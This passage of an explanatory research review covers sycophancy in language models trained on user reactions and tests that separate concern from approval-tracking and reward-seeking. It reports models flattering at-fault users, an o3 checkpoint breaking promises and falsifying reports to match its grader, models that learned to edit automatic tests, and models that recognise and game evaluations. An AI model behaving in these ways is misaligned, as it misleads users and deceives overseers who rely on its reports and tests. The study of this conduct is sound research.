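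The model endorsed 34 per cent of at-fault posters before training, by Qwen3.6's labels, and 34 to 36 per cent after training without any validation-seekers. Each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers raised the figure by about 3 points by Qwen3.6's labels and 4 by Gemma-4's. This trend describes the average better than any single model, because individual runs varied a good deal. In one run with RLVER's own mix, the endorsement rate changed more than in one with 50 per cent validation-seekers.

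Models trained with more validation-seekers also changed more in other ways, which could have explained the result. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared models that training had changed by the same amount, and those trained with more validation-seekers still endorsed more at-fault posters. In the saved versions trained without validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters never changed by more than 3 points, however much training had changed the model.

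### A lower bar for everyone

A model might endorse more at-fault posters because it has become worse at recognising fault, or because it recognises fault as well as before but has lowered its threshold for siding with the poster. Signal-detection theory separates these two changes. The model can be modelled as scoring each post by how blameless the poster seems and endorsing every poster who scores above a threshold. Posters who are not at fault score higher on average than those who are, but the two groups' scores overlap.

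Two numbers describe the model's behaviour:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of not-at-fault posters that the model endorses, and F is the same share for at-fault posters. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and higher shares become positive. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the model's threshold for endorsing a poster, measured from the midpoint between the two averages, so a lower c means that the model endorses people more readily.

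The untrained model endorsed 61 per cent of not-at-fault posters and 34 per cent of at-fault ones. Since z(0.61) is 0.28 and z(0.34) is −0.41, d′ is 0.69 and c is 0.07. If training raised the two rates to 75 and 48 per cent, the z values would be 0.67 and −0.05, giving a d′ of 0.72 and a c of −0.31. These two rates are illustrative, but 75 per cent lies within the range that Zhang and colleagues measured after training on RLVER's mix. The last row of the table shows the result if the model endorsed more at-fault posters but no more not-at-fault ones.

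| | Not at fault, endorsed | At fault, endorsed | Discrimination d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Lower bar (illustrative) | 75% | 48% | 0.72 | −0.31 |
| Worse discrimination (illustrative) | 61% | 48% | 0.33 | −0.11 |

The measured results resembled the middle row. For a 50-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers, c fell by 0.46 when measured with Qwen3.6 and by 0.69 with Gemma-4, while d′ rose slightly, by 0.12 and 0.06. The model's replies distinguished between the two groups about as well as before, but the model had become more likely to take any user's side.

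Lowering the threshold for endorsement gives more blameless posters the support they deserve. The untrained model withheld its endorsement from 39 per cent of the posters the forum had judged blameless. With the illustrative rates, the lower threshold adds endorsements for 14 of every 100 blameless posters and 14 of every 100 at-fault ones. If the two groups are equally large, the share of endorsements that go to people at fault rises only from 36 to 39 per cent. Someone who already knows he was in the right loses nothing from this change, but it harms people who are in the wrong and might have apologised if the chatbot had told them so. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of them would have apologised.

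### Asking for an honest answer

Users can ask a model not to flatter them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding lines such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly" to some versions of the posts and requests for reassurance to others.

Across the six runs with 24.6 or 50 per cent validation-seekers, training raised endorsement of at-fault posters by 12.7 percentage points when they made no request and by 11.1 points when they asked for honesty, according to Qwen3.6. Asking for honesty thus reduced the increase by about 13 per cent, but the uncertainty range runs from below zero to 34 per cent, so the data are compatible with either no protection or a modest amount. In the five runs the researchers had chosen in advance for this test, the increase for people who asked for honesty was typically about three-quarters of the increase for people who asked for reassurance.

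Part of the problem existed before training, when the same request lowered the model's endorsement of at-fault posters by only 3.7 percentage points according to Qwen3.6 and 0.8 according to Gemma-4. A larger or newer model might follow the request much better, but training this one raised its endorsement without making it any more responsive to people who said they wanted the truth.

The researchers found the same pattern with eight other wordings that they had chosen in advance. With a third, more lenient judge, endorsement also rose with the share of validation-seekers, but by only about 1 percentage point for each 10-point increase in that share.

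### Why the model serves the average

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains what happens when feedback depends on hidden context, meaning information the learner cannot see. In RLVER, each user's private goal is hidden context, because it affects the reward but is missing from the model's input. The model has to use one rule for users who look the same to it but want different things, so training favours the rule that earns the most reward across all of them.

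Suppose that validation-seekers give an endorsement a reward of 0.9 and a candid reply 0.5, while everyone else gives 0.7 to both. If a quarter of users seek validation, the average reward is 0.75 for endorsing and 0.65 for candour:

endorsing: ¼ × 0.9 + ¾ × 0.7 = 0.75

candour: ¼ × 0.5 + ¾ × 0.7 = 0.65

Endorsing people earns a higher reward on average, even though three-quarters of users are indifferent. If no users sought validation, the two averages would be equal and training would not favour either approach.

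Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a gap like this changes a model. They analyse an idealised form of training that raises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting point:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favours reward. Suppose the model initially endorses at-fault posters 34 per cent of the time, and β is 5. The gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of endorsement by exp(0.5), about 1.65, raising the rate to 46 per cent. If half the users seek validation, the gap is 0.2 and the rate rises to 58 per cent, while if none do, the rate stays at 34 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles Zhang and colleagues' results.

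The effect also depends on how often the model endorsed such posters to begin with. If it had done so only 1 per cent of the time, the gap of 0.1 would have raised the rate to just 1.6 per cent. Moderate pressure therefore has little effect when a model is already confident about an answer, but it can have a large effect when the model is undecided. Models are probably undecided more often about who was at fault in a quarrel than about questions of fact.

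Shapira and colleagues also looked for such gaps in existing reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies increased agreement on the questions where agreeing scored higher, and reduced it on the others. Whether optimising a reward makes a model more sycophantic therefore depends on which replies the reward favours.

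They suspect, but have not tested, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote a message also rates the reply, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. If they are right, this would apply to nearly all the signals a chatbot can collect from its users, since users, like the man describing the quarrel, judge the replies to their own messages.

#### Scores and choices

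The form of the feedback also affects whose wishes count. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and asks them whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather see something else. Suppose they make up 80 per cent of users, and seeing the information leaves each of them 1 unit worse off but each of the other users 20 units better off. The average benefit is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1, or 3.2 units, so the chatbot should show it. But if users only choose between replies with and without the information, 80 per cent of the choices go against showing it.

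Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training on such choices ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. The score reflects how often people prefer a reply but loses much of the information about how strongly they feel. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone, even with unlimited data.

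RLVER's emotion reward is a score, so strong reactions count for more than mild ones. This would help if a few people badly needed candour and the rest hardly minded it, but it would do harm if a few people reacted furiously to any criticism, because avoiding their anger could outweigh everyone else's mild preferences.

One response is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. A reply that delights some users and harms others would then have a wide range, and a cautious developer could train on the lower end. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data that mixed ratings of helpfulness with ratings of harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25.1 per cent of jailbreak prompts. Using the lower end of the predicted range reduced this to 13.4 per cent in their best version, with a small loss of accuracy in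 judging helpfulness. They did not test the method on emotional conversations.

### When the model knows what each user wants

If hidden goals cause the threshold shift, revealing them should change the result. Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with RLVER's mix, but stated each user's goal either in the model's instructions or in the user's first message. The model now targeted its endorsements at posters whose stated goal was validation, endorsing at least 96 per cent of them whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the untrained model did.

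This agrees with what Williams and colleagues found when their model could see clues about its users. It also suggests a problem with giving users more control over a chatbot's personality, which OpenAI proposed after its update went wrong. People who want candour could say so and would get less unwanted flattery. But if training rewards approval, people who ask for validation could receive it almost regardless of what they have done.

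Neither version of the training made the model's endorsements depend more on who was at fault. When users' goals were hidden, the model endorsed everyone more readily, and when the goals were stated, it endorsed people largely according to what they had asked for. The emotion reward depends on how pleased each user is, not directly on whether the model is right about who was at fault.

Evidence from the training supports the explanation based on hidden goals. A user's opening message only weakly indicated what they wanted. During training, the share of simulated users seeking reflection or analysis whom the model endorsed rose from 71 to 92 per cent. The model rarely challenged anyone in any of the conversations that GRPO compares, so users who wanted criticism seldom had the chance to reward it.

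### Tests that miss the change

A developer who used common tests would probably not have noticed any of this. On a standard sycophancy test, the Qwen models that Zhang and colleagues trained scored within about 4 percentage points of the original. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, the original scored 50.3 and the trained models scored between 48 and 58, but their scores were unrelated to the share of validation-seekers. A third test measures how often a model validates people, but it usually counts a warm reply as validating even if the reply also names the poster's fault. The trained models' scores on it hardly rose and sometimes fell.

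Williams and colleagues had the same difficulty with tests of sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, their model scored no differently than before training, because it behaved badly only with people the tests did not include.

Zhang and colleagues' test works because it separates people who are at fault from people who are not. They also applied it to models that other teams had trained for empathy and released publicly. Five of the six usable models endorsed at-fault posters who asked for honesty more often than the models they were trained from. The largest increase was in Kardia-R1, from 30 to 64 per cent. The version of RLVER trained with GRPO rose by only 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the judge. The researchers had predicted that two of the models would show the effect, but only that version of RLVER clearly did. The other, MINT-4B, showed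 no increase according to one judge and a very small one according to the other.

These comparisons cannot identify the cause because each team used different data, rewards and training methods. They still suggest that developers of emotional support models should check for the problem before release.

S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Break RLVER?*, tested different qualities and reached a more favourable result. They wrote six types of conversation with difficult simulated users, including some who try to manipulate the model or press it for unconditional validation. They ran 480 conversations across all the models they compared. The version of RLVER trained with PPO and written reasoning scored 0.963 for how the conversations ended, while the untrained model of the same size scored 0.761. None of the trained model's conversations broke down, and it detected users' hidden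 intentions 47 per cent more often than the untrained model.

S K and colleagues also measured how well the models tracked users' emotional states, separately from how well they improved them, and found no significant difference between RLVER and the untrained model. In these conversations, training made the model better at getting a good reaction but not measurably better at following what the user felt. The researchers limit this finding to the models' visible behavior with one family of simulators and do not treat it as evidence about internal understanding. They also did not test whether the model endorsed users who were at fault, so a good result with a user who demands validation does not show whether the model was right to give or refuse it.

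### Whose reactions count

The runs without validation-seekers are the best evidence that learning from people's reactions need not teach a model to flatter people. Those models were trained with the same method and the same kind of emotion reward, but endorsed at-fault posters about as often as before. The one exception was a run with another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which endorsement rose by about 6 percentage points even without validation-seekers, so something else must explain part of that model's change.

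Zhang and colleagues also replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation by a language model that was not given the user's goal. When the share of validation-seekers rose from zero to 50 per cent, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty still rose by 13.1 percentage points, compared with 17.4 under the emotion score. The conversation included the user's responses, so users' wishes probably still influenced the reward. Using an outside grader evidently does not remove the effect if that grader gives higher ratings when users are happy.

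A developer can choose the mix of simulated users but has much less control over real ones. People who rate replies may differ from people who don't, and nobody has measured how many of ChatGPT's users privately want validation. The same mechanism could have contributed to the GPT-4o update, but the experiment does not show that it did. Zhang and colleagues tested mainly one small model with one simulator, and the Reddit posts they used called for a single reply.

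Leaving validation-seekers out of the training also has a drawback. Some people who want to hear that they were not to blame are right, and a model that is never trained with them may not learn to reassure them well. The researchers suggest adding users who reward a challenge. This should make the model less ready to validate people, but if it gets no better at telling who is right, it would also withhold support from more people who deserve it. The man would have reason to prefer the model that Zhang and colleagues trained on validation-seekers if his manager really did treat him unfairly.

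A better reward would depend on whether the support was warranted. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when a reply agrees with a user who is wrong, just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. In the example where a quarter of users seek validation, a penalty of 0.1 would cancel the gap and leave endorsement at 34 per cent. The researchers derived the penalty mathematically but did not train a model with it. Using it would require a reliable way to detect when a user is wrong and when a reply agrees with them.

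Zhang and colleagues tried their own penalties, with inconsistent results. One that depended on who was at fault removed endorsement in one run, partly removed it in another and left it in a third, though it preserved deserved support better than a penalty on every endorsement. The method was unreliable even though the simulated users came with written backgrounds. With a real user, the model would have only the man's own account of what his manager said.

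## How to tell concern from imitation and reward-seeking

Imitation, approval-tracking, reward-seeking and concern can all produce the same kindly worded reply to the man. To tell them apart, researchers need situations in which helping him, pleasing him and earning a high reward require different replies. Psychologists faced this problem much earlier in their studies of people.

### How psychologists separated motives

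Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, illustrate the problem with two colleagues, Suzie and Frank. Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive to Frank one morning. Frank, who is well off, wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert at the weekend. Her attention fits both explanations, which Batson and Shaw compare to having one equation with two unknowns. After lunch, Suzie finds that her father has sent her two concert tickets. She no longer needs Frank to get to the concert, and she walks past him and invites John, which shows that she had been attentive to Frank because she wanted to go.

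The concert was Suzie's ultimate goal, something she wanted for its own sake, and charming Frank was a means to it. Batson and Shaw call a motive altruistic if its ultimate goal is another person's welfare, and egoistic if its ultimate goal is one's own. People who enjoy helping can still be altruistic if the enjoyment is a by-product. To identify a motive, researchers list the goals that could explain the behaviour, then change the situation so that a person can reach one goal without the others.

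Batson and Shaw consider three egoistic reasons for helping: to gain a reward such as praise, to avoid a punishment such as guilt, and to relieve one's own distress at seeing someone suffer. A person can achieve each of these goals in different ways.

| Helper's ultimate goal | Is a failed attempt enough? | Is it enough if someone else helps? | Is it enough to leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining a reward | Often | No | No |
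| Avoiding punishment | Often | Yes | Only with a good excuse |
| Relieving one's own distress | No | Yes | Yes |
| The other person's welfare | No | Yes | No |

Parts of this table also apply to chatbots. A model seeking the man's thanks would have little reason to suggest that he ring his sister, whereas a model concerned about him would value her help as much as its own. A model avoiding blame could recommend a counsellor and do nothing more. But a developer may also have rewarded such suggestions in training, so one reply that mentions his sister would be weak evidence of concern.

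The best-known human experiments used the last column of the table. Batson and four colleagues described two of them in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (1981). In the first, 44 female students watched another young woman, "Elaine", apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take the remaining shocks in her place. Elaine was acting, and the students saw her on videotape. The researchers told some students that they could leave after the first few shocks and others that they would have to watch to the end. They also varied how much empathy the students felt by describing Elaine's values and interests as similar to the student's own or different.

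If people help in order to relieve their own distress, they should help less when they can simply walk away. If they want Elaine's suffering to stop, walking away achieves nothing, and an easy exit should make no difference. The results fitted the first prediction when empathy was low and the second when it was high:

| Share who offered to take the shocks | Escape easy | Escape difficult |
|---|---|---|
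| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

Each group had only 11 students, so the difference between 91 and 82 per cent is one person and the drop from 64 to 18 per cent is five. The experiment alone would be weak evidence. Toi and Batson (1982) found a similar pattern with 84 students, who could help "Carol", a fellow student with two broken legs, to catch up on her course. When escape was difficult, Carol would be back in their class in a wheelchair. When it was easy, she would study at home and they would never have to see her. Among students with low empathy, 76 per cent helped when escape was difficult and 33 per cent when it was easy, compared with 81 and 71 per cent among those with high empathy. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an overview for general readers, counts more than half a dozen experiments that used this logic and reports consistent results.

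Robert Cialdini and colleagues proposed in *Empathy-Based Helping* (1987) that empathy makes people sad and that they help in order to feel better. On this reading, students with high empathy turned down an easy chance to leave the room because leaving would not have cheered them up. In the team's experiments, people encouraged to empathise helped less if an unexpected reward had already lifted their mood, or if they believed that a drug was keeping their mood from changing. Batson's group replied with experiments in which people with high empathy still helped when they expected something else to cheer them up soon.

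Cialdini and other colleagues later argued instead, in *Reinterpreting the Empathy–Altruism Relationship* (1997), that people who empathise come to see part of themselves in the other person, so helping her is partly helping themselves. When they took this sense of "oneness" into account, empathic concern no longer predicted most kinds of helping. Their participants only imagined what they would do for a stranger, a friend or a relative. But the objection applies quite well to the Elaine experiment, which raised empathy by making Elaine seem similar to its participants.

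By 1991, Batson and Shaw could cite more than 20 experiments as evidence against various egoistic explanations of helping. The escape experiments make it unlikely that empathic people help simply to relieve their own distress, but they don't rule out explanations that nobody had listed beforehand. Tests of a chatbot have the same weakness. However, researchers can copy a model and put the copies in different situations, which is an advantage over Batson's experiments, where he had to compare different people.

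### What happens when a model learns to sound warm

Of the four possibilities described, surface imitation is the easiest to produce on purpose. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to sound warmer and checked whether their answers stayed correct.

Researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and facts. The rewrites contained more expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns, informal language and validation. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewrites. The training used no user ratings or reward model, so the models had only the new wording to learn from.

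Each model then answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The researchers asked each question in 18 versions. Some versions added a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model or how much depended on the answer. Half of the versions included a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The original and warm models together gave 439,792 scored answers.

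The warm models made more mistakes in every kind of test:

| What the user's message contained | Additional errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.43 |
| An emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The team also trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, which was direct, brief and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that fine-tuning alone did not cause the warm models' errors. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of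 knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

#### Why the press figures differ

Reports of this study give percentages that seem to conflict. A press release from the Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, says that warm chatbots made "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", and an article by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) calls them up to 30 per cent less accurate. The paper's abstract says the error rate rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, which is a much larger increase. For example, a model whose error rate rises by 10 points, from 10 to 20 per cent, makes twice as many mistakes. The abstract's range is also above the average rise of 7.43 points, so it presumably describes particular models and conditions.

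The Indian Express reported that the warm models were 60 per cent more likely to answer incorrectly. That figure, 60.3 per cent in the paper, is the same average rise expressed relative to each test's starting error rate. The team's earlier preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gave 59.7 per cent. Relative figures look dramatic when mistakes were rare, because a rise from 4 to 9 per cent is only 5 points but more than doubles the errors. The widely quoted 40 per cent is also a relative rise, but in how often warm models affirmed a user's false belief.

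The two versions also report the effect of sadness differently. The *Nature* paper compares the gap of 11.9 points with the average of 7.43 and describes it as 60 per cent larger. The preprint compares it with a baseline of 6.8 points, from a slightly different analysis, and says that the gap nearly doubled. The percentage-point figures are the safest to use.

#### What the warm models had learned

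A model can evidently sound more caring while serving people less well, and the difference was largest with sad users. In an example on the Oxford Internet Institute's page about the project, most models correctly dismiss the idea that coughing prevents a heart attack, but a warm model may call coughing an interesting response. A person who cared about the user would want to get this right, especially if the user was already upset.

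But the warm models had learned more than wording, because they also reacted to sadness by giving worse answers. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who write warmly are often reluctant to contradict others, so a model that copies the language may copy the reluctance too. They did not test this explanation, and part of the effect might come from the rewrites, since a model trained to validate feelings could start to validate beliefs.

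In either case, these models became more sycophantic without any reward for winning approval. So the fact that a chatbot flatters people doesn't show how it learned to. It may have learned from users' reactions, or it may write like people who avoid arguments.

The study mainly used factual questions, where mistakes are easy to spot. The researchers report early evidence that warm models also side with users too readily in personal disputes. They do not claim that every way of making a model warm has this drawback, and they suggest training on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

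### Rewarded behaviour and the pursuit of reward

A model trained on users' reactions may learn to please users without ever considering a grader. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour. On his account, a model may come to pursue reward as a goal, but it need not want the reward or even know that it exists.

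If simulated users cheer up whenever the model admits it missed the point, and their mood sets the reward, training will make such admissions more common. It may do so by strengthening a simple habit of apologising to curt people, or a more flexible tendency to look for whatever will improve the user's next message. The flexible tendency is approval-tracking but not reward-seeking, because it involves no belief about how the conversation is scored.

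Højmark and colleagues mention a simpler case, a program that learned to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Instead of finishing the race, it circled endlessly and crashed into targets that earned points. It exploited its reward very effectively without any awareness of being in training or any concept of a grader.

If a reward-seeking model came to believe that graders now preferred blunt replies, it would become blunt, even with users who disliked bluntness. But an approval-tracking model would keep pleasing people until further training changed its habits.

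Turner's argument shows that training on reward does not have to produce a reward-seeker, but leaves open how often it does. Language models are trained on a lot of text about how developers train them, so they can form beliefs about graders, which the boat-racing program could not do. Working out what a grader rewards also helps in almost every training task, so training has many opportunities to reinforce it.

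### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tested for reward-seeking by giving a model new beliefs about its grader and observing whether its behaviour followed. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but the model might not believe it, or might recognise a test and do what it thought the testers wanted. The researchers instead trained the belief into the model with synthetic documents, which are invented texts written as if a claim were true. Their method, contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning, has five steps:

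1. The researchers choose two behaviours that exclude each other, such as keeping a promise and breaking it to finish a task.
2. They invent two worlds. In one, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished.
3. A language model expands each description into thousands of news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents. These cover what the grader and the leadership prefer but never show an AI system acting on it, so the trained model has no behaviour to copy.
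4. One copy of the model trains on the documents from the first world, and another copy trains on those from the second.
5. Both copies attempt the same task, and the researchers compare how often each shows the behaviour.

For a behaviour f, the result is:

gap = R(grader wants f, leadership does not) − R(leadership wants f, grader does not)

Here R is the share of attempts in which the model does f. A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader, and a negative one means it tends to side with the leadership.

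The documents describe the leadership as well as the grader because a model told only about the grader might infer that users or developers shared the grader's preferences, and change its behaviour to serve those people. Højmark and colleagues saw this happen in early trials. Because the grader and the leadership have opposite preferences, the model can't satisfy both.

#### Promises that depend on the grader

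The researchers applied the method to checkpoints, or saved versions, from the training of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In the main honesty test, the model had to complete a coding task that required a file-editing tool, but a supervisor would give it the access it needed only if it promised never to use that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
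|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it learned anything from the documents. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise most of the time, so its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would score well. The same two checkpoints differed in a similar way in a test where they could falsify a report to regulators.

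Percentages can understate a gap when a rate is close to 0 or 100 and can't change much further. Højmark and colleagues therefore compared log-odds in their coding tests, ln[R / (1 − R)], where R is the rate as a fraction. On this scale, the gap in broken promises would be about 0.7 for the earlier checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

In the coding tests, the conflict was over harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 kinds of task, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents described conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law. So the later models had not simply become more willing to follow any authority they had read about.

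#### A model trained to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to reward-hack. Their training rewarded code that passed automatic tests, and they had learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how much each model's choice between two ways of writing a list in code depended on which one the grader preferred. After the reward-hacking training, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research's impression had also been that Kimi K2.5 learned to pursue reward less strongly than gpt-oss-120b.

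The researchers also tested the method on models with known aims, training separate copies of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and the leadership. It did less well with the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues think that this model had learned its role poorly and that the original model already favoured the grader. This is a problem for using the method to study empathy, because a model that pleases users is the easiest to mistake for one that cares about them.

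These experiments all concerned coding and honesty, and the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the results do not show that any released chatbot comforts people to earn a high score. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They also note that a chat model trained on people's preferences may be most aware during conversations of what is rewarded, which is a good reason to run a test with emotional conversations.

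### Where the four descriptions predict different replies

Several changes to the man's case should distinguish the four descriptions. The predictions in the table follow from the definitions of those descriptions and are not experimental results.

| Change | Surface imitation | Approval-tracking | Reward-seeking | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for candour | Adds phrases such as "to be honest" to the usual comfort | Is as frank as he seems to enjoy | Is frank if it believes graders reward frankness | Tells him what matters, even if he then dislikes it |
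| Approval and later benefit conflict | Writes whatever usually follows such a message | Gives him what pleases him now | Picks whichever it believes scores higher | Favours the later benefit and leaves the choice to him |
| The model believes no one is grading | No change | No change | May stop making the effort | No change |
| Distress appears in an unfamiliar form | Answers the literal request | Adapts once he seems displeased | Looks for signs that a grader would notice | Tries to find out what is wrong |

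#### Asking for candour

Suppose the man says he wants to know whether he was partly to blame for the scene in the meeting. A model that reassures him regardless is probably not acting out of concern. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on validation-seekers often responded to such requests this way. A frank answer is harder to interpret, because he asked for frankness and may be pleased to get it. A model that tracks approval could give the same answer, and so could one that follows instructions. The test also needs cases in which he did nothing wrong, because otherwise a model that criticises everybody would pass.

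#### Approval against later benefit

The resignation letter example distinguishes these two outcomes. A model that suggests waiting until morning gives up some approval, but it may still be seeking reward if it predicts that graders like restraint.

The model may also be following a rule such as "advise people to sleep on it". Batson and Shaw allow that people also sometimes help to uphold a principle, a motive they count as neither altruistic nor egoistic. To distinguish rule-following from concern, a researcher could change the facts so that waiting is bad advice. If the man's contract renews automatically at midnight and he has wanted to leave for a year, a concerned friend would help him write a short, polite letter now. A model that still told him to wait would look more like a rule-follower, unless it had misunderstood the contract.

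#### No grader

If a model behaves differently when it believes nobody is grading it, that is evidence of reward-seeking, because the belief should matter only to a reward-seeking model. If its behaviour stays the same, the model may be imitating, pleasing the user or concerned for him, but it may also be a reward-seeker that has strong habits or did not believe it was ungraded. "No one is grading this conversation" is an odd thing to read in an ordinary chat, and a capable model might well take it as a sign of a test. Beliefs that the grader and someone else want different things are more useful, because we can predict from them which way a reward-seeker's behaviour will change.

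#### Unfamiliar distress

People do not always express distress in words familiar to a model. The man might never mention his feelings but ask the model, for the seventh time in an evening, to reword a two-line email to his manager. A model that had learned only to answer sad words with gentle ones would simply reword it again. Another model might ask whether something about the email was worrying him.

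That question would show some skill at working out what he feels, but not necessarily concern. The models that Williams and colleagues trained also picked up subtle differences between users, and used them to select whom to mislead. A model that failed the test could still be disposed to help him but not have detected that anything was wrong. This test is therefore best at detecting imitation, and researchers would have to combine it with one in which pleasing the man and helping him require different replies.

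A model may also fit different descriptions on different occasions. Batson and Shaw point out that a person can have altruistic and egoistic motives at once, and that these add up when they favor the same action. A chatbot might care about the man's interests when he would disapprove only mildly, but give in when he becomes angry. Researchers could measure this by gradually increasing the disapproval and recording when the model's advice changes.

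### A proposed contrastive test for empathy

The method Højmark and colleagues used for coding could be adapted to emotional support. The experiment below is a proposal for doing this, and its figures are invented.

The researchers would need two reasonable, easily distinguished ways of replying to someone who is upset. For example, one reply could begin by acknowledging the person's feelings and the other by asking what happened. They would then write documents for two worlds. In world A, graders of supportive conversations give higher scores for acknowledgement, but long-term studies show that people are better off a month later if the listener began with a question. In world B, graders prefer the question, but people are better off after acknowledgement. The researchers would train one copy of the model on each set of documents, then have both copies talk to the same simulated users.

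Suppose the copy from world A begins with acknowledgement in 80 per cent of conversations and the copy from world B does so in 35 per cent. The gap is +45 points, and the model is following the grader. If the figures are reversed, the gap is −45 points, and the model is following what it believes will help.

This comparison would not separate concern from approval-tracking, so the experiment needs a second pair of worlds. In one, people enjoy acknowledgement more but benefit more from the question, and in the other the reverse is true. Graders would have no known preference in either world. A concerned model should choose the response that benefits people more, while an approval-tracking model should choose the one they enjoy more. In a third pair, graders could prefer the response people enjoy less, which would separate reward-seeking from approval-tracking. A model that only imitates surface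 patterns should show small gaps throughout, because the documents would contain facts about preferences and outcomes but no conversations to copy.

However, an approval-tracking model might ignore the documents and respond only to how the user reacts in the conversation. It would then show no gap and look like an imitator. Researchers could detect this by having the simulated users respond warmly to one kind of opening in half of the conversations and to the other kind in the rest. A model would be tracking approval if it switched to whichever opening users responded to warmly, even when its documents described that opening as less helpful.

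The experiment would also need models with known aims. Researchers could train one copy to please users, one to satisfy graders and one to choose whatever the evidence indicates will help, then check that they can tell the copies apart using the method. The poor result for the user-pleasing model in the coding tests suggests this might take several attempts. Because some copies would hold false beliefs about what helps people in distress, they should talk only to simulated users.

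Even a large gap in favour of later benefit would not rule out that the model chooses the helpful reply because it believes its developer wants it to. Researchers could test this with further documents in which the developer's wishes conflict with the user's benefit, but a model may find such documents hard to believe because most developers say they want their models to help people.

### If the model recognises the test

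A reward-seeking model that suspects it is being tested can pass by giving the reply the testers want. Højmark and colleagues reproduce examples of this. In one, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that choice. In another, a model took a stated grader preference to be a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also treated a conflict between the grader and users as a test and submitted the code users preferred.

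Putting the beliefs into the weights makes the test less obvious, because the prompt then contains an ordinary task. The researchers searched their models' written reasoning for doubts about the implanted beliefs and found no clear cases. But written reasoning omits some of what affects a model's behaviour. In the team's tests of two o3 checkpoints, 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts contained reasoning about graders, while 39 to 42 per cent ended in an action aimed at the grader. Højmark and colleagues are unsure whether the method will keep working on more capable models, which might detect that someone has altered their beliefs.

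A chatbot could be more likely to recognise a test when the conversation is emotional. Its training has probably included many test cases in which a distressed user asks for something unwise, and a message about sending a furious resignation letter tonight may resemble one. Calmer conversations, such as the one about the two-line email, would be harder to recognise as tests but also harder to score.

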